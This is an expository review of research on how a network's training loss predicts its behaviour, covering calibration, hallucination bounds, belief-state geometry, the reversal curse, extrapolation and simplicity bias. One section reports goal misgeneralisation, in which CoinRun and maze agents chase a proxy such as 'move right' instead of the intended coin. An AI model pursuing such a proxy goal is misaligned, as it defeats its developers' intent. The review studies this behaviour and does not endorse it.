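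A model that is right only 60% of the time could lower its loss by reducing the probability of every phrasing of its most probable answer. But it produces text one token at a time, so it would have to start adjusting at the first token, before it has produced the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expected calibration only where the model can easily estimate, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. They tested whether it can by attaching a small set of trainable weights to the model and training them to output that distribution. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

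They made three predictions. Base models (those with pretraining only) should be calibrated when they answer directly. Reinforcement learning and similar methods may destroy calibration, because these methods don't minimise cross-entropy. Writing out reasoning before the answer may also destroy it, because the model often can't predict which answer its reasoning will lead to.

More than 650 evaluations largely agreed. They covered models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights and four sets of maths and general-knowledge questions. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including the smallest, while many of the post-trained ones were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned with cross-entropy were both better calibrated than a version that also went through preference training. When base models wrote out their reasoning,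 they became underconfident on maths. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well under 100% of the samples.

It is unclear how much of this counts as advance prediction. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that others had made versions of the three predictions before, and OpenAI had already published plots in 2023 in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibrated afterwards. The test with the extra weights is more impressive. On the school problems, the better these weights could learn a model's distribution of answers, the better calibrated the model was. The argument from training to calibration still has gaps, because Nakkiran and colleagues proved the link between calibration and the absence of an easy improvement, but only weaker versions of the other steps.

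### Hallucination

The same reasoning leads to a less welcome prediction, that a well-trained base model will produce plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues start from a yes-or-no task in which one has to decide whether a plausible statement is valid. Half of the test statements come from the training distribution, which they assume contains no errors. The other half come evenly from the set E of possible errors. Any language model can do this task if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

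err ≥ 2 × err_class − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_class is its error rate on the yes-or-no task, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The term δ is the difference between the total probability of all statements above the threshold under the model and under the training distribution.

To prove the inequality, let A be the set of statements above the threshold. Then 2 × err_class is the share of training text that falls outside A plus the share of possible errors that fall inside it. The model gives each error in A a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of possible errors in A is at most the probability that the model generates one of them. The share of training text outside A is, to within δ, the probability that the model generates a statement outside A. Such a statement is either an error or one of at most |V| valid statements,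 each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. Adding these bounds gives the inequality.

Suppose we multiply the model's probabilities for all the statements in A by the same factor, then rescale so that the total is 1. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of the loss under this change. If δ isn't close to zero, this simple correction would lower the loss, and a well-trained model should already include it. The argument for calibration relies on the same premise, but this one needs only a weaker form of it, because it involves only one threshold.

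For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, a more specific bound follows. Let s be the share of the N training examples that are the only mention of their fact. With 99% probability,

err ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 log N)/√N − δ,

where 364 is the number of wrong dates per person. The reason for counting single mentions goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the probability of meeting something new by the share of a sample that had appeared exactly once. If 20% of the birthday statements are single mentions, Kalai and colleagues expect base models to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The guarantee is weaker for small datasets. With a million examples the third term is 0.118, so the bound is below 8% even if δ is zero, but with a billion examples that term is only 0.005.

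People knew that language models hallucinate long before this theorem, so hallucination alone isn't evidence for it. The link between hallucination and single mentions is the part an experiment could refute. The bound assumes that the questions come from the same distribution as the training examples, and that the correct answers are random and independent. If the model can infer a fact from other facts, the bound for arbitrary facts doesn't apply.

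The definition of an error matters too. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is anything in the distribution of documents. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true, so results in that framework are partly about novelty.

Kalai and colleagues don't consider hallucination inevitable in general. A program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates, but the inequality implies that it has a large δ, so it models text poorly. Developers can move a model towards this behaviour after pretraining, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so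 guessing always has the higher expected score. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a wrong answer loses 9 points and a right one earns 1, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 90%. This is also a loss argument, with a test score in place of the loss. It covers which answers score well, but not how reinforcement learning shapes a model's motives.

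### Sensitivity to how probable the answer is

Real models might share both calibration and hallucination with a very good predictor. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) instead used the training objective to predict where models would fall short. One of its predictions was that a language model would be more accurate when the correct answer is probable as text, even on tasks where that probability is irrelevant.

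Word frequency wouldn't affect the best possible predictor's answers on a task where the input fully determines the output. For example, if a cipher shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, knowing the shift makes the decoded text certain, however strange it is. But a model that decodes imperfectly might have evidence that favours the right word over a wrong one by only 20 to 1. That is enough if the two words are equally common. If the wrong word is 100 times more common, combining the evidence with the word frequencies gives odds of 5 to 1 for the wrong word. So the prediction that word frequency affects accuracy depends on both low loss and imperfect decoding, and the effect should shrink as decoding gets more reliable.

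*Embers of Autoregression* used ciphers because enciphered text is rare, which made errors likely enough to study. It found that accuracy varied substantially with how common the task was and how probable the example was. According to *Strategy-Induct* (2026), Prabhakar and others also showed in 2024 that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B did well on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common online, and less well on other shifts, although the procedure is the same for every shift.

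The first results were mixed on whether reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, escape this. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 on shift ciphers, Pig Latin, swapping articles and reversing lists of words. Like the five other models tested, o1 was more accurate when the correct output was more probable. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025), the reasoning model o4-mini did much better than GPT-4o on the Atbash cipher, which reverses the alphabet and is rarer in training text than the shift cipher. That suggests reasoning helps with unfamiliar variants, but it doesn't fully explain the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which isn't a reasoning model, did better still, and most models solved almost none of the more complex ciphers.

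*Strategy-Induct* could still improve the shift-cipher results of weaker reasoning models such as o3-mini on its low setting. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved greatly since then. If the leading models of 2026 decode such ciphers without errors, the probability of the answer can no longer affect their accuracy on these tasks. The effect could still appear on harder tasks where they make errors.

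### Does good prediction require a model of the process?

A stronger claim is that a network can only predict well by learning the process that generates its data. The argument for this is clean when the process has hidden states. Suppose a machine holds one of two coins. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20%, and after each toss the machine switches coins with probability 10%. An observer who sees only the results starts out 50% confident that the machine holds coin A. After one head this rises to 80%, or 74% once we allow for a possible switch. After a second head it is 84%, again allowing for a switch. This number, the observer's belief, contains everything in the history that matters for predicting future tosses.

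The probability of heads on the next toss is 0.2 + 0.6 × belief, so a network that outputs the right probability has computed the belief, at least implicitly. The argument is weaker with three coins, because the belief consists of two independent numbers while the probability of heads is still a single number. Two different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next toss but different predictions for later tosses. A network could store the full belief for later use, but a transformer (the standard design for language models) can access the whole context at every token, so it could instead work out what it needs each time.

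In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers represent beliefs about the hidden state of the process that generates their data. One of their processes has three hidden states, so we can draw each belief as a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that an observer can reach form a fractal. They calculated this fractal from the process, then trained a transformer on the tokens alone and recorded its residual stream, the list of numbers that the layers update at each position. A linear projection of these numbers closely resembled the predicted fractal.

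This is a good and unusually detailed example of an advance prediction. Its main limitation is that the researchers fit the projection to the target pattern, so the result shows that the network contains the information in a simple form, but not how much the network relies on it. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) offers a partial mechanism. It describes attention, the operation that moves information between positions in a transformer, as building up the belief from earlier tokens. It also reports that recurrent networks, which have a different design, contain the same geometry.

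Large pretrained models are a harder case. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) looks for this geometry in such models when the prompt contains a sequence from a hidden-state process. The paper also considers a rival explanation, comparing the models with a rule that uses only the last few tokens. In the two-coin example, each time the coin might switch, the influence of earlier tosses on the belief shrinks by at least a fifth (in log-odds), so a rule based on the last 20 tosses gets the next probability right to within about one percentage point. A network could therefore have almost the lowest possible loss without tracking the belief exactly.

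### Planets without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens of simulated orbits from ten million solar systems. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy if the model had learned Newtonian mechanics, because the force follows directly from the masses and the distance between them.

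The transformer predicted forces poorly. A program that searched for formulas to fit its predictions found a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. For one sample, the best formula was the cosine of a cosine of the planet's mass, and it didn't include distance. When Vafa and colleagues gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

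Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello, where several kinds of network learned to predict moves from records of games. The networks' top predictions were legal moves about 90% of the time or more. To test whether the networks had learned the board, they fine-tuned them on small artificial tasks whose answers depended only on the board. The transformer scored 0.62 for treating different boards differently, where 1 is perfect, while a transformer with no training on Othello scored 0.84. The networks tended to group together boards that allow the same next moves. One network, fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, often produced a wrong board with exactly the right legal moves. We'd expect this from the loss, because if players choose at random among the legal moves, the board affects the next move only by determining which moves are legal.

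The orbits need a different explanation, which *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes largely to how the coordinates were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The tokens for neighbouring bins start out as unrelated as those for distant bins, so the network has to learn which positions are close together. In the trained network, a linear readout of the coordinates from the tokens reached an R² of only 0.86, which is a poor basis for computing distances.

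They therefore trained new networks on a simpler problem, one planet with continuous coordinates, and added noise to the past positions during training so that the networks learned to recover from small errors. What these networks learned depended on how much of the past they could use. Below is the R² for reading two kinds of quantity from their internal activations with a linear formula:

| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
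|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A network given two positions has to work from the planet's current location and speed, as Newton's laws do. A network given 100 can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, much as Kepler described orbits. Two exact positions would determine the orbit here, but a longer history averages out noise, so giving the networks more history lowered their loss while making them less Newtonian.

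Kepler's ellipses accurately describe the orbit of a single planet around a fixed sun, so the training data did not favour computing forces over fitting ellipses. The context length the designers chose determined which method the network learned. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would predict better in situations outside the training data.

### The reversal curse

Facts about people give an even simpler case. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported that language models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the experiment used invented celebrities so that the models couldn't have read about them before. Some training sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Others put the description first,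 but were about different people. The models therefore had practice with both kinds of sentence, but saw each fact in only one order.

The loss on the sentence about Barrington rewards only predicting her name at the start and predicting the film once the name is there. A network that can also name the director when given the film has the same loss on that sentence as one that can't. A network's failure to do this is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that a good predictor learns the facts behind its text, even though anyone who knows that Barrington directed the film can answer in either direction.

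Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of tokens of training data, because a few facts get most of the mentions and most facts get very few, often in only one order. They trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact when reversing it. With the same total computation, these models answered reversed questions far better than models trained the ordinary way.

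Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) studies models that learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage, so they sometimes have to predict the name from the description. It also points out that swapping two names isn't always a fair test. The correct reverse of "Ann is the mother of Ben" is "Ben is the child of Ann". *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proposes a remedy for ordinary left-to-right models.

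*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) found that models succeeded at reversal only if training had made them predict the entity that the reversed question asks for, and that they seemed to store the two directions separately. If so, these remedies work by adding the missing predictions to the loss, and the model still doesn't learn one fact that it can use both ways. It is unclear how often the leading models of 2026 fail this way on real facts, since their training text probably states facts about well-known people in both orders.

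### Which conditions separate the successes from the failures

The most important condition is that the correct output depends on the thing in question, in contexts common enough to affect the loss. With two hidden coins, the correct probability for the next flip reveals the belief exactly. In Othello, the correct output depends only on which moves are legal, and the networks learned something close to that. Reversed questions about Barrington never appeared in training, so the networks' answers to them didn't affect the loss.

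The network must also be able to learn the behaviour easily. Correcting overconfident answers is simple and lowers the loss on many questions at once, which is probably why calibration appears even in small base models. Calibration disappears when the model would have to predict the result of a long calculation in advance.

Even when both conditions hold, a model may be able to compute the same output in several ways. A model can predict orbits using either forces or ellipses, and the encoding and the context length determined which it used, much as the scale of the inputs did in the corridor with the coin. Claims about a model's internal process therefore require a further premise that claims about its outputs on familiar text don't.

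Some of the disagreement may also come from differences between the tests. Shai and colleagues, like Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, tested whether a linear formula can recover a quantity from a network's activations. Vafa and colleagues tested what a network learns next from a few examples of a new task, which is stricter because a network can contain information that it doesn't use on a new task. Until someone runs Vafa and colleagues' test on the Newtonian network, we won't know whether it would learn new tasks about forces any faster.

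## Networks with the same loss that behave differently on new kinds of input

Two networks with the same training loss could in principle do completely different things on new kinds of input, because adding a function that equals zero on all the training inputs doesn't change a network's loss. In practice, how much they differ varies a lot from case to case.

### Continuing a sine wave

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained networks to reproduce the sine function between −π and π, then tested them between π and 3π. One network received the raw number x as its input. Another with the same architecture received sin x and cos x instead. They compared two other methods in the same way. One was TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables of data, whose weights stayed fixed throughout. The other was SINDy, which searches for a short formula. These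 are the average errors as a percentage of the function's average size:

| Method | Input | Error inside the training range | Error outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | x | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| Neural network | sin x, cos x | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | x | 0.2% | 226.2% |
| TabPFN | sin x, cos x | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| SINDy | x | 0.0% | over 9,999% |
| SINDy | sin x, cos x | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The network with the raw input fitted the training range as well as the other network did, but outside that range its error was above 100%, the error that always answering zero would give.

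The second network's success is unsurprising, since one of its inputs was the value it had to predict. The two inputs also place every x on a circle, and the test points fall on the same circle as the training points, so the network never has to extrapolate. But choosing these inputs required knowing that the function was periodic. If the true function had been a polynomial that resembles the sine between −π and π, the same network would have been off by 99.8% outside that range.

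The sum of the first five terms of the sine's Taylor series, up to x⁹, is such a polynomial. It differs from the sine by only 0.007 at x = π, but at x = 3π it is about 796, while the sine is zero.

Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit on how well data from the training range can separate two candidates like these. Suppose the candidates differ by ε (as a root mean square) over that range, and each of n measurements has random noise of size σ. Then no method can identify the true candidate, whichever of the two it is, with a probability above

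Φ(√n × ε / (2σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For the sine and the polynomial, ε is about 0.00145. With noise of 0.1 and 1,000 measurements, the limit is 59%, which is only slightly better than tossing a coin. Getting to 99% would take at least 100,000 measurements.

A dozen measurements at x = π + 1 would work just as well, because the two functions differ by 0.14 there. A few measurements where the functions differ clearly can therefore be more useful than many where they nearly agree. If two candidates agree exactly over the training range, ε is zero and the limit stays at 50% however much data we collect there.

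Choosing good inputs doesn't always make a network extrapolate well. In another experiment, the training data came from x² for x between 1 and 2, where an exponential curve fits almost as well, and the test range went up to 10. Taking logarithms of both x and y turns x² into a straight line. Linear regression on the logarithms had a 3.2% error in the test range, but a neural network using the same logarithms had an 83.3% error. Unlike sine and cosine, the logarithm leaves new inputs outside the training range, where the network didn't continue the line.

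Architecture can also affect whether a network generalises to new kinds of input. In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) trained recurrent networks to predict the next step of ten-dimensional signals generated from simple three-dimensional systems such as the Lorenz attractor. A network without an extra trained layer before its output fitted the training data but failed on systems it hadn't seen and on rotated versions of the familiar ones. With the extra layer, it succeeded on both. The layer worked best when it was as wide as the input, so forcing the signal through a narrow layer can't fully explain the improvement.

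### Language models with the same pretraining loss

Language models seem to have less scope to differ in this way, because all models with the lowest possible cross-entropy make the same predictions on text from the training distribution. But they can still compute those predictions differently, which may affect how they behave once developers fine-tune them for something else.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, tested this with artificial text, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They generated the text from a random grammar, a process with hidden states, and OPT, an existing language model that they restricted to its 2,000 most common tokens. They trained models with 2 million to 730 million weights to fill in masked tokens until the loss levelled off, in the best cases close to the minimum. Then they either fine-tuned the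 whole model or fitted a linear classifier to its internal activations, and measured how well it learned new tasks, such as identifying a grammatical category at a certain position in a sentence's parse tree.

Models with almost the same pretraining loss differed on the new tasks. Accuracy kept rising with further pretraining after the loss had levelled off, and larger models did better than smaller ones. A training objective added to make a model worse at the new tasks did so without changing its loss.

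An extreme case is a lookup table that outputs exactly the true probabilities. No model can have a lower loss, but a linear classifier did worse with the table's probabilities than with a trained model's activations. So training gave the model something useful that isn't necessary for minimising the loss.

The better performance of larger models on new tasks supports the same conclusion. A large network can copy a small one by setting its additional weights to zero, which would give it the small network's loss and its weaker performance on new tasks. Training found a better solution instead. Liu, Xie and colleagues attribute this to the training algorithm favouring flat solutions. They proved a version of this for SGD near the minimum loss, and found that among models with the same pretraining loss, flatter ones did better on the new tasks.

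These experiments used older and smaller models than today's language models, and models trained on real text don't get close to the minimum loss. For the grammar and hidden-state data, the new tasks also used sentences from the same source as pretraining, so the models faced new questions about familiar inputs. The paper acknowledges that pretraining loss usually correlates strongly with performance on later tasks. Loss seems to predict that performance well when models differ substantially in loss, but poorly when their losses are nearly equal.

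Even the random seed, which sets the starting weights, can change how a network computes its answers. Levine describes small networks that learn the multiplication table of a finite group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, such as the hours on a clock face under addition. Networks that learn clock addition represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, and networks for other groups use a more general version of the same idea. The choice of frequencies, or of their equivalents in other groups, varies from one seed to the next. All the choices can produce the right answers in the table, so these differences in method may never change the behaviour.

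### CoinRun

The corridor example is a simplified version of a game called CoinRun, in which a program generates the levels at random. The agent starts at the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, researchers trained agents from screen images on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was next to a wall at the right-hand end of every training level. The researchers then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random place that the agent could reach.

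The trained agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. This was consistent across several random seeds. The paper calls this behaviour goal misgeneralisation, because the agents kept their skills but used them for something other than the intended goal. It distinguishes this from cases where an agent stops doing anything sensible in a new environment.

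It is hard to measure how often this happens, because an agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that moved or jumped right at random got it in 55.50%. So most of the agent's successes were probably accidents, and the remaining difference could easily come from its skill at avoiding monsters. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it.

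The original paper used a different baseline, an agent that can't see the coin, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Its agents missed the coin somewhat less often than that baseline, so the coin may have had some effect on their behaviour.

"Move right" and "go to the wall at the end" would produce the same behaviour in all these levels. To tell them apart, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, which fits "move right" better.

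Another part of the same network, the critic, generalised differently. The critic estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its current position, and training uses these estimates to improve the agent's actions. Its estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. The critic and the part that chooses actions share most of their layers and trained on the same levels, but they learned different proxies.

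The researchers also built a maze in which position couldn't serve as a proxy for the goal. Agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random place, and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They went to the gem in 89% of the cases where the red line didn't block the way to it. Either choice was consistent with the training reward, because the target in training was always both yellow and a line, so choosing the gem was a mistake only if the developer had meant the agents to seek the line shape.

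The paper connects these cases to what D'Amour and others called underspecification in 2020. Many patterns explain the training distribution equally well, so developers may need to supply extra information to choose between them.

### How much varied data removes the proxy

In the paper, the agents missed the coin far less often when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000. Placing it randomly in more levels reduced the misses further.

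This is a problem for the simplest pessimistic argument, which is based on the fact that nearly all the rules that fit the training data are wrong. Countless rules would reach the coin in those 2,000 levels and do something useless in other levels, but the agents mostly learned to go to the coin. Low loss alone doesn't explain that, so the training method must have favoured the intended rule over the useless ones once "move right" no longer fitted the data.

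However, the coin was placed in the same way in those 2% of levels as in the test levels, so the test input was rare in training rather than new. We'd learn more from testing agents on positions they never encountered in training, and two experiments come close to this. In a replication of CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could also collect coins elsewhere. The results were worse in a maze where a mouse had learned to find cheese in the top right corner. When researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, the agents improved as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

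The 2% figure doesn't carry over to other tasks either. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, point out that the CoinRun experiments tried no share between zero and 2%. They built three simpler maze games and varied the share of training levels that separated the proxy from the intended goal, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Under ordinary training, these are roughly the shares at which agents stopped following the proxy:

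| Game | Proxy | Share of levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in a corner | Go to the corner | 10% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys, even when there are few chests to open | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | 1% |

A theorem in the same paper shows why small shares may fail. Suppose total reward runs from 0 to 1 and the proxy differs from the goal in 1% of training levels. An agent that follows the proxy perfectly loses at most 0.01 in average reward, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible average may produce such an agent. The theorem shows only that this can happen. It doesn't cover inductive bias, so it can't explain why one game needed ten times as many varied levels as another. Training for much longer slightly reduced the share needed in the dish game, as we'd expect from the corridor, where the right rule eventually overtakes the proxy.

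Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested training methods that automatically look for the useful levels by choosing those with high regret, where the agent's reward falls far short of the best possible reward. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese isn't in the corner, so those levels appear more often in training. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked when only 1% of the original levels separated the two goals, and some worked with fewer.

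The method that could both edit levels and calculate the exact best reward worked in all three games at every tested share of separating levels above zero. Outside such games, developers usually have to estimate the best reward. When the same method used estimates, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. When the share was zero, these methods could find separating levels only if their edits could create them.

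### Are proxies the normal outcome?

One interpretation of these experiments is that we should expect trained systems to learn proxies, because complex environments contain many of them and some are easier to learn than the goal. Another is that proxies are a minor problem, because a small amount of varied data removes them.

The experiments show that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but they are a poor guide to how often it does, because researchers designed each game so that a proxy the network was likely to learn would match the goal in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* says that an available proxy isn't sufficient for goal misgeneralisation, which also depends on whether the training method favours the proxy over the goal.

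The optimistic reading has better support when developers know what the proxy is. They can add a few per cent of levels that rule it out, and the agents mostly generalise as intended. But the CoinRun researchers knew to move the coin because they had set up the ambiguity themselves. Regret-based methods depend less on such knowledge, but they still need a way to generate the unusual situations and a reward that is correct in them.

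Armstrong and colleagues instead asked a person to resolve the ambiguity. Their algorithm compared the training levels with images from 50 new levels, without any reward information from the new ones, and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to getting the coin and getting to the right. After a person picked the coin, further training raised the agent's success rate from 59.13% to 71.70%. An agent that pursued the average of the two goals, with no human choice, reached 65.42%. So a single human choice can help a lot once someone has found the right options to choose between. The researchers' company owns the algorithm and hasn't made its details public, so the result is hard to check. The algorithm also has the advantage of seeing images from the new kind of level.

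The optimistic reading seems right for these games, where one proxy caused most of the failures. It is much less clear that it applies to a language model, whose training data may contain many ambiguities that nobody has listed.

### The smallest version of the coin task

The experiments above mostly fit Levine's September 2026 assessment that the extrapolation gradient descent selects is "something we observe after the fact rather than predict". Researchers found the preference for colour over shape by testing the agents, and the 1% and 10% thresholds by trying different shares. The sine wave is an exception, but only someone who already knows the true function can easily foresee that sine and cosine inputs will lead to success.

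Levine turns the gap into a precise problem about the corridor. A two-layer network learns to imitate the best actions by gradient descent on the logistic loss. In a share ε of the training episodes, the coin is in a random place. The network is then tested in a situation where "move right" and "go to the coin" require different actions. The problem is to find a formula for the probability, over random starting weights, that the network moves right, in terms of ε, the number of hidden units and the encoding of the input.

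The encoding decides the outcome for linear policies, but with a hidden layer the starting weights can also matter. Suppose the input is (1, 2) when the coin is on the right and (1, −2) when it is on the left, and the coin is always on the right in training. A linear agent trained from zero weights would go to the coin whichever side it was on, because the coin signal is stronger. A second agent has two hidden units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of the inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. Its score is the sum of their outputs, each multiplied by an output weight.

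Suppose the first unit starts with input weights (0, 1) and output weight 1. Its output is positive in training, so gradient descent strengthens it, moving its input weights in the direction (1, 2). When the coin is on the left, the weighted sum of the unit's inputs is negative throughout training, so the unit contributes nothing to the network's output.

The second unit starts with input weights (0, −1). In training its weighted sum is −2, so it outputs zero, the loss has zero gradient with respect to all of its weights, and gradient descent never changes them. When the coin is on the left, the unit outputs 2. The agent then walks away from the coin if the unit's output weight started at 1, which makes the score 2, and goes to the coin if it started at −1, which makes the score −2.

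The two agents have exactly the same loss at every training step, and the sign of one starting weight determines what each does in the new situation. Episodes with the coin on the left would make the second unit active in training, so gradient descent could correct it.

This example shows that both outcomes are possible, but not how likely each is. Levine notes that very wide networks follow the same rule as linear policies under certain technical conditions. The problem is still open for networks of finite width.

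## Adding a preference for simple solutions to the argument

The two corridor agents with hidden units had the same loss throughout training but did opposite things afterwards, so we need another premise besides low loss to predict which behaviour training will produce. The usual one is that training finds the simplest network among those with low loss. If behaviour B is also the simplest behaviour that gives low loss, then the trained network should show B on new inputs. This premise would be enough to make a prediction, because the simplest rule that fits the training data also determines the outputs for other inputs. But we can test the argument only once we know what "simplest" means.

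### Three meanings of "simple"

A solution might count as simple because its weights are small, because it has a short description, or because training finds it early. Even in tiny cases, the simplest solution by one of these criteria may not be the simplest by another.

If the linear agent in the corridor has a = 2 and b = 1, and the coin is always on the right in training, the rule "go to the coin" gives a score of 1 with weights (0, 1), and "move right" gives the same score with the smaller weights (0.5, 0). The smallest weights that give this score are (0.4, 0.2), with a length of about 0.45, and they are a mixture of the two rules. This mixture has the longest description of the three solutions because it uses both signals in a particular ratio, while "move right" has the shortest because it ignores the coin.

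The order in which a network learns solutions can disagree with both of the other meanings of simplicity. Suppose a network must add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. A very short program does this for every pair, while a list of 3,000 memorised answers takes up about 20,000 bits. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, studied small transformers that memorise the training answers first and find the general rule much later. They learn the memorised solution first even though it takes longer to describe and, with enough training examples, needs larger weights than the general rule.

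### Which patterns networks learn first

The mathematics is cleanest for the order in which networks learn. Levine describes a result by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli about deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several tables of weights in turn, with no nonlinear steps in between. These networks can compute only linear functions, but their training is nonlinear because the weights in different layers multiply one another.

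Under certain assumptions about the inputs and the starting weights, the task splits into independent patterns, called modes. Each mode has a strength s, which measures how strongly that pattern in the input correlates with the output, and a is the strength the network has learned so far. With two layers, a is the product of two weights u and v, and the loss for the mode is ½(s − uv)². Gradient descent with tiny steps changes u at a rate proportional to v(s − a), and v at a rate proportional to u(s − a). If u and v start out equal, they stay equal, and their product follows

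τ·da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ sets the time scale. Learning is slow at first because a is small, then speeds up, and stops when a reaches s. Starting from a₀, the time to reach half of s is

t = (τ/2s) × log((s − a₀)/a₀).

With a₀ = 0.001, this is about 3.5τ for a mode with s = 1 and about 6.2τ for a mode with s = 0.5. At 4.5τ, the network has learned 89% of the stronger mode and 15% of the weaker one. If a task has several modes whose learning times are far enough apart, the training loss falls in steps, with a long plateau before the network learns each mode.

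In a network with one layer, by contrast, τ·da/dt = s − a, and every mode that starts from zero reaches half height at 0.69τ, however strong it is. So the order in which the modes are learned comes from the second layer and the small starting weights. If both modes start at 0.1 instead of 0.001, they reach half height at 1.1τ and 1.4τ, which are much closer together.

"Simple" in this example means "strongly correlated with the output". The order in which the network learns the two modes doesn't affect the final result of training, since it eventually learns both completely. We can therefore predict a trained network's behaviour from learning order only if training stops early, or if the patterns it learns first leave little error for later ones to correct.

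Real networks aren't linear, but they seem to begin in a similar way. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, trained networks on yes-or-no tasks, such as telling animals from objects in CIFAR-10, and compared them with a linear classifier throughout training. While a network was still less accurate than the linear classifier, the classifier's answers contained nearly all of the network's information about the correct label.

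In one task, the network had to separate the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five. When the network had become as accurate as a linear classifier, that classifier accounted for 80% of the network's performance. A classifier with the same accuracy but random errors would have accounted for only 31%. This comparison is somewhat generous, because many linear classifiers do equally well and the researchers picked the one that best matched the network, but it is still notable that any of them matched it so closely.

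Later in training, the network became more accurate than the linear classifier but kept most of its similarity to that classifier, even after fitting every training image. The researchers found a similar but less clear pattern when they compared an 18-layer network with networks of two, four and six layers. They acknowledge that the number of layers may be a poor measure of simplicity, and that the right measure may depend on the data, the architecture and even the starting weights.

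Nakkiran and colleagues also analysed a toy case where a model keeps a simple rule while memorising the exceptions to it. Each input has one number that matches the label except in a share p of cases, and a second non-zero number at a random position in a huge list. Almost no two training examples share that position, so a linear model can use the second number to memorise the exceptions. Gradient descent from zero on n examples gives the first number a weight of (1 − 2p) × n/(n + 1) and fits every label. On a new example, the second number's weight is almost always zero, so the first number decides the prediction, which is right with probability 1 − p. With p = 10%, the model's accuracy is 100% in training and 90% on new examples, the same as the simple rule achieves alone on new examples.

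### Grokking and small weights

In grokking, which Power and others reported in 2021, networks memorise the training examples first, and their accuracy on new examples rises to nearly 100% only after much more training. If networks always learned simple rules before complicated ones, we would expect them to memorise last.

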